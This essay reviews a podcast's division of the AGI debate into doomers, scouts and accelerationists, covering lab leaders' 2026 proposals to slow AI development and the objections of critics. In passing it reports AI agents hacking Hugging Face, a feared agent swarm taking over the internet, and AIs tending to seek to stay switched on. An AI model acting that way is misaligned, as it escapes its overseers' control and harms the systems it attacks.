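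A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, including Amodei. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They left open whether anyone should use the tools. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

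On 12 September Amodei said it was time to use them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up the development of better AI since about that summer. Second, he had seen in the Hugging Face attack what a swarm of agents could do, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each lab, having companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

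Amodei still thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when Tegmark's institute called for a pause. In his view, models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from them, and an extra year or two would be useful. This is a reasonable point about research, but it is less convincing about politics, since rules and treaties take years to negotiate and starting early would have helped.

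Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. Hoffman had predicted that a call to slow down would reach only the people already inclined to listen, yet this one drew support from fierce competitors. But agreeing in public required very little of them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that by early December the labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House and Congress had passed no new law.

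Amodei's answer was to ask for one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wanted from legislation in November:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release or a training run
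- evaluators inside every frontier lab, with roughly the access of an employee
- a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to build its successors
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

VandeHei and Allen say the suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. Amodei wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company", a reason very close to Hoffman's worry about the conscientious. Hoffman concluded that calls to stop are futile, while Amodei concluded that the rules must bind everyone.

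David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. In October he had been somewhat milder about a bill he attributed to Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of its ideas "could be reasonable" for true frontier companies. He objected that the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training would eventually cover startups too.

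Sacks's complaint fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Paperwork and audits burden small companies more, but a waiting period for models that could build much stronger ones would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. A sensible threshold would therefore answer much of the complaint, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

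### Where the lab heads belong now

Amodei is now a scout by Mills's rule, which sorts people by what they want done about AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Scouts reject a ban for the same two reasons, and the testing and outside evaluators he supports are scout remedies. He also denies that his "race to the top" on safety means rushing to build a safe AI before others build an unsafe one, though Mills's episode gives him roughly that motive. He still says authoritarian states must not reach AGI first.

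Amodei's statements make him a scout, but his company has moved only part of the way toward what he asks for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race while Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model from November to January, and it waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones. These are real steps, but the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei would impose on everybody. He could fairly reply that a lab that slows down alone loses ground.

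Altman went further in November, when he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed in writing shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Under their proposal, labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman counts as a scout too, but this requirement is close to the conditional prohibition that Soares and Hinton signed.

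There is less evidence about the other two. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which is a scout's position, though a vague one. Musk supported the direction of the September plan, but VandeHei and Allen list no proposal from him in November, and one favorable response is weak evidence for reclassifying him.

If at least Amodei and Altman are counted as scouts, the accelerationists become easier to define. Thiel, Andreessen and Verdon all think fear of AI does more harm than good, which is also Mills's short summary of the camp. Hoffman would be the only one left who accepts that AI could destroy humanity and still wants it soon.

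## Is the scheme fair?

By the end of 2026, Amodei and Altman were asking for much of what the scouts ask for, and a listener could move them to the scouts' camp. People who fit no camp and a camp whose members object to its name are harder problems for the scheme. No published review seems to have examined this three-way division of the debate, so the objections come mostly from Mills's guests and the later episodes.

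### The skeptics

Doomers, scouts and accelerationists all assume that AGI could arrive fairly soon and would change nearly everything, so the scheme has no place for anyone who doubts this. Mills delayed covering the skeptics because they had little influence on the people closest to the technology, and Longview did not release "The AI Skeptics" until 20 February 2026. At about 75 minutes, it is about 20 minutes longer than either the scouts episode or the accelerationists episode, but it has to cover three groups.

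Influence is a poor test of who deserves a hearing, as Mills's own history of the field shows. Symbolists, who tried to build thinking machines out of explicit rules, dominated AI research for decades. Connectionists, who preferred artificial neural networks, got so little respect that it surprised Mills. A reporter who mapped the field by influence in the 1970s would have left out connectionists like Geoffrey Hinton, though every leading model now uses neural networks.

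A better defense of Mills's scheme is that his camps disagree over what to do about AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is a sales pitch hardly needs a plan for it. This works fairly well for the first of his skeptics but badly for the other two.

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with about 85,000 subscribers, thinks the whole business is a grift. Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain* gives a hostile but detailed account of his interview. Zitron called AI a marketing term and said that Hinton's warnings help the companies because a frightening product sounds powerful. When his interviewer brought up private emails from 2017 in which Altman, Musk and Sutskever discussed their fears about AGI, Zitron dismissed the men as "bloviating rich guys". The emails are decent evidence that the fear was sincere, since the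 men were not addressing customers, though the fear could still be mistaken.

Asked in February whether so much money and talent might still produce something transformational, Zitron said no: "We are at the limits of what these things can do." But the models had plainly not reached their limits. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and by September, according to Amodei, AI was speeding up its own development.

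Zitron's claims about money are harder to dismiss. In November 2024 he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, compares this with Meta's results: revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and another 30% in the first half of 2026. Meta is obviously not dying, but its operating profit rose only 10% in that half-year, which means its costs rose about 45%. In Newcomer Podcast's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), released in June, Zitron argued that AI brings its customers no real return and that the two labs hide its true cost behind subscription prices. A technology can work very well and still lose money for its sellers, so improvements in the models do not make that argument wrong.

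Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, thinks the labs are taking the wrong approach because large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, cannot reach AGI without new ideas. He has long favored hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His view is hard to assess because labs no longer just train bigger language models. They also train them to reason at length and connect them to other software. If such a system became an AGI, Marcus could say that these additions were the new ideas he had asked for, and his opponents could credit the language model. To settle the dispute, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea.

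Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI is powerful but expects people to adopt it slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity, which did little for factories until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around electric motors, a process that took decades. Narayanan told the EFF, a digital rights group, that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to think most tasks are like chess, where machines reached the human level and then quickly went far beyond it. He thinks most work is different. A doctor, for example, is limited more by what medical research has found than by how fast she thinks.

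Figures from 2026 partly support him. In Gallup's third-quarter survey, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. AI reached half of US employees within four years of ChatGPT's release, which is fast compared with electricity, but most of that use is still limited.

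We can't learn much from this about the danger that Hinton and the doomers describe. Their feedback loop, in which AI builds better AI, would run inside a few labs, and the labs adopt their own tools first. So Narayanan could be right about hospitals and law firms but wrong about OpenAI. He could answer that a lab is an institution too, with limited chips and experiments that take time. His dispute with the three camps should probably focus on how much those limits would slow the loop.

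### Bannon and the question of power

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, appeared on 27 January 2026 with Joe Allen, the technology editor of his show *War Room*. According to Longview's notes for the episode, Bannon regards AI as a turning point for the whole species. He blames "broligarch" elites for pushing "techno-feudalism", and he warns that the public is underwriting labs it cannot see into while losing jobs, leverage and eventually autonomy. He wants to break up the big technology companies, force the leading labs to be transparent, and block what he calls "AI amnesty", meaning measures that would override the states' power to oversee AI.

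Mills's rule puts Bannon among both the scouts and the doomers. He wants transparency, which is a scout's remedy, but he also signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, as Soares did. His most distinctive demand, breaking up Google, fits neither camp, since none of Mills's scouts or doomers builds a case on it. A break-up would change who owns AI without obviously making it safer. If Boeree is right about the race, it might make things worse, because every lab would have more rivals to fear. Bannon could reply that smaller companies would be unable to afford the race.

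Mills had good reason to drop Mike Brock's story of a plot. But the question of who should hold power over AI then almost disappeared from the scheme, apart from the scouts' worry about a coup. The question came back only through a guest whose politics were very different from those of Brock's critique of DOGE.

One advantage of sorting people by remedy is that it shows agreement across political lines. Mills told Digital Disruption that the issue had not yet split along party lines, and gave Bannon's concern about existential risk as an example. Bannon and Hinton signed the same text, which sorting people from left to right would have hidden.

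### One intellectual family

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the camps are much closer than they look. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the wish to build AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the people who expect paradise from AGI and the people who expect extinction both believe in a godlike machine that will decide humanity's future, and this belief draws attention away from the harm AI companies already do. They would rather have engineers build systems for a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

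The podcast contains a good deal of evidence for this family tree. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg all took part in the Extropians' forum, and Thiel, who backed Yudkowsky's institute, was also an early investor in DeepMind and OpenAI, as Mills told Digital Disruption.

But this history doesn't fit everyone. Hinton came to his fears after a career in neural networks, and Alex Williams came to accelerationism through socialism. The origin of a belief also doesn't show whether it is true. For example, whether a superintelligence could take over doesn't depend on what its builders read in the 1990s.

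Gebru and Torres's argument is more damaging to the idea that three camps cover the debate. The camps share a premise, though they disagree about almost everything else, so a listener who has heard all three may reasonably conclude that nobody serious disputes that premise.

### What the names suggest

Mills sorts people by what they want done, but of his three names only "accelerationist", someone who wants to go faster, describes that. "Doomer" describes a forecast. The scouts largely share that forecast, so calling only the other camp doomers makes the scouts sound less frightened than they are. "Scout" describes a virtue. The name may be especially flattering among people who read about AI risk, because Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021) had already made the scout a model of someone who tries to see things as they are.

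Mills therefore uses an insult from their opponents to name the doomers and a compliment of his own to name the scouts. The doomers might have called the scouts gamblers. Mills could have avoided the problem by using the plain verbs "stop", "prepare" and "accelerate", as Longview does in its own summary. These are duller, but nobody would have had to start an interview by rejecting one of them.

However, each camp got an episode in which its own members made the case. Longview promised "the best case for the worst case scenario" from the doomers and introduced them as former idealists about technology. Sam Harris, introducing Longview's first episode, said that its makers represent both sides "in a way that I really don't". He is not an independent judge, since they interviewed him for the series, but he was admitting to a bias of his own. If any camp got too little time, it was the accelerationists.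 The two worried camps had an episode each, while the accelerationists' episode had to fit lab heads, investors, a socialist, Hoffman and Verdon into 54 minutes.

Mills, who once leaned toward the doomers and scouts, now keeps an open mind. He told Digital Disruption that he grew up in a fundamentalist faith, expecting God's apocalypse in his lifetime, and that leaving it left him averse to anything apocalyptic. He tries to allow for that aversion when he listens to doomers. He thinks they have become much better at explaining themselves. They used to rely on the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. He found the example brilliant but confusing. He thinks the accelerationists have put less work into their case because they are winning anyway.

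I see no sign that he treats any camp's guests unfairly.

Mills's interests show more clearly in what he counts as the debate. He told the same interviewer that existential risk is the part that interests him most, and all three camps are positions on it. A reporter who cared mainly about jobs or political power would probably have included Bannon or Narayanan in the scheme from the start.

### The man charged with attacking Altman's home

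Grouping people by their goal alone has a drawback that became obvious in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Altman's house in San Francisco. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), they also allege that he told guards at OpenAI's headquarters he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

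Longview's team had contacted the young man several months earlier. He posted on Discord, a chat platform, as "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He had mentioned "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" to a producer, an apparent reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of a health insurer. In his interview, he explained how he came to believe that humanity would survive only if someone stopped AGI.

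By Mills's rule, that belief makes him a doomer, like Soares and Leahy, who want a treaty and national laws. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt through protests and lobbying, published a statement about the attack. A group in either of the other camps would hardly have needed to. The scheme ignores the means people would use to reach their goals. Simply separating those who favor force from those who favor persuasion would not be enough, because Yudkowsky would let governments bomb a data center to enforce a treaty. Unlike the conduct that prosecutors allege, this would be action by states under an agreed law.

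Every cause has some violent supporters, and people do not usually rename the cause because of them. It is also unclear how much ideas had to do with this case. Moreno-Gama's lawyer called it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), and in May a judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation (Newsday, 2026). The district attorney maintains that the attack was targeted.

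Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to state and federal charges, including attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco reported. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that the defense was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

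Longview released its interview two days after his first court appearance, under the title "Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words". Longview called him the attacker although no court had found that he was, which is a more serious labeling fault than using the word "doomer".

### Three questions in place of three camps

Mills's rule uses only one question, what people want done. Adding two questions about what they believe gives a different picture.

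| | Is AGI near? | Could it cause extinction? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Perhaps; he sets no date | Yes, almost certainly | Halt it worldwide by treaty |
| Hinton | Yes | Yes | Require testing; prohibit superintelligence until it is safe |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Slow it by law, without a pause |
| Hoffman | Probably; his case hardly depends on it | Yes, but AI lowers the total risk | Build, release and adjust |
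| Narayanan | No | He doubts it | Strengthen institutions; regulate particular uses |

Hinton, Amodei and Hoffman give similar answers to the first two questions but differ on the third. This supports Mills's decision to sort by remedy, because a scheme based on fear would have grouped them together. Narayanan differs from them on the first question. The label "skeptic" describes that difference, so readers can infer little from it about remedies. Marcus signed the March 2023 letter that asked labs to pause, so his position on what should be done has been closer to Leahy's than to Zitron's.

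If the first two questions allow only yes or no, and the third only stop, prepare or speed up, there are 12 possible combinations. Each of Mills's names covers four of them, and some of those four have little in common. A person who wants AGI stopped because it will kill everyone is a doomer, but so is a person who expects no catastrophe and wants it stopped to protect jobs. Mills has no separate name for people who, like Hoffman, think AGI could destroy humanity and should still come soon. People who think the danger is real but far off, as Leahy did before he saw OpenAI's language models, would have good reason to prepare and no reason to hurry, but they have no separate name either.

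Some remedies do not fit the third column. In another episode of Longview's series, Hinton says the only realistic way for people to coexist with something much more intelligent is for it to be "the mother and us to be the baby". He is describing what kind of AI to build rather than how fast to build it.

Twelve camps would be too many for a podcast, and Mills had already cut eight or nine down to three. One survey suggests that he could have cut them to two. For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and how they reacted to the field's arguments and to common objections. Their answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control.

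Field's respondents were less divided about whether to worry, with 78% agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Many experts therefore share the doomers' concern without knowing one of the main arguments for it.

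The survey is small, and because it focused on beliefs, it was unlikely to separate doomers from scouts, who believe much the same things. Still, Yudkowsky, Hinton and Amodei would presumably all fall in the second cluster and Narayanan in the first. Mills's three camps therefore leave out the main division that Field found among experts, and his listeners did not hear about it until February.
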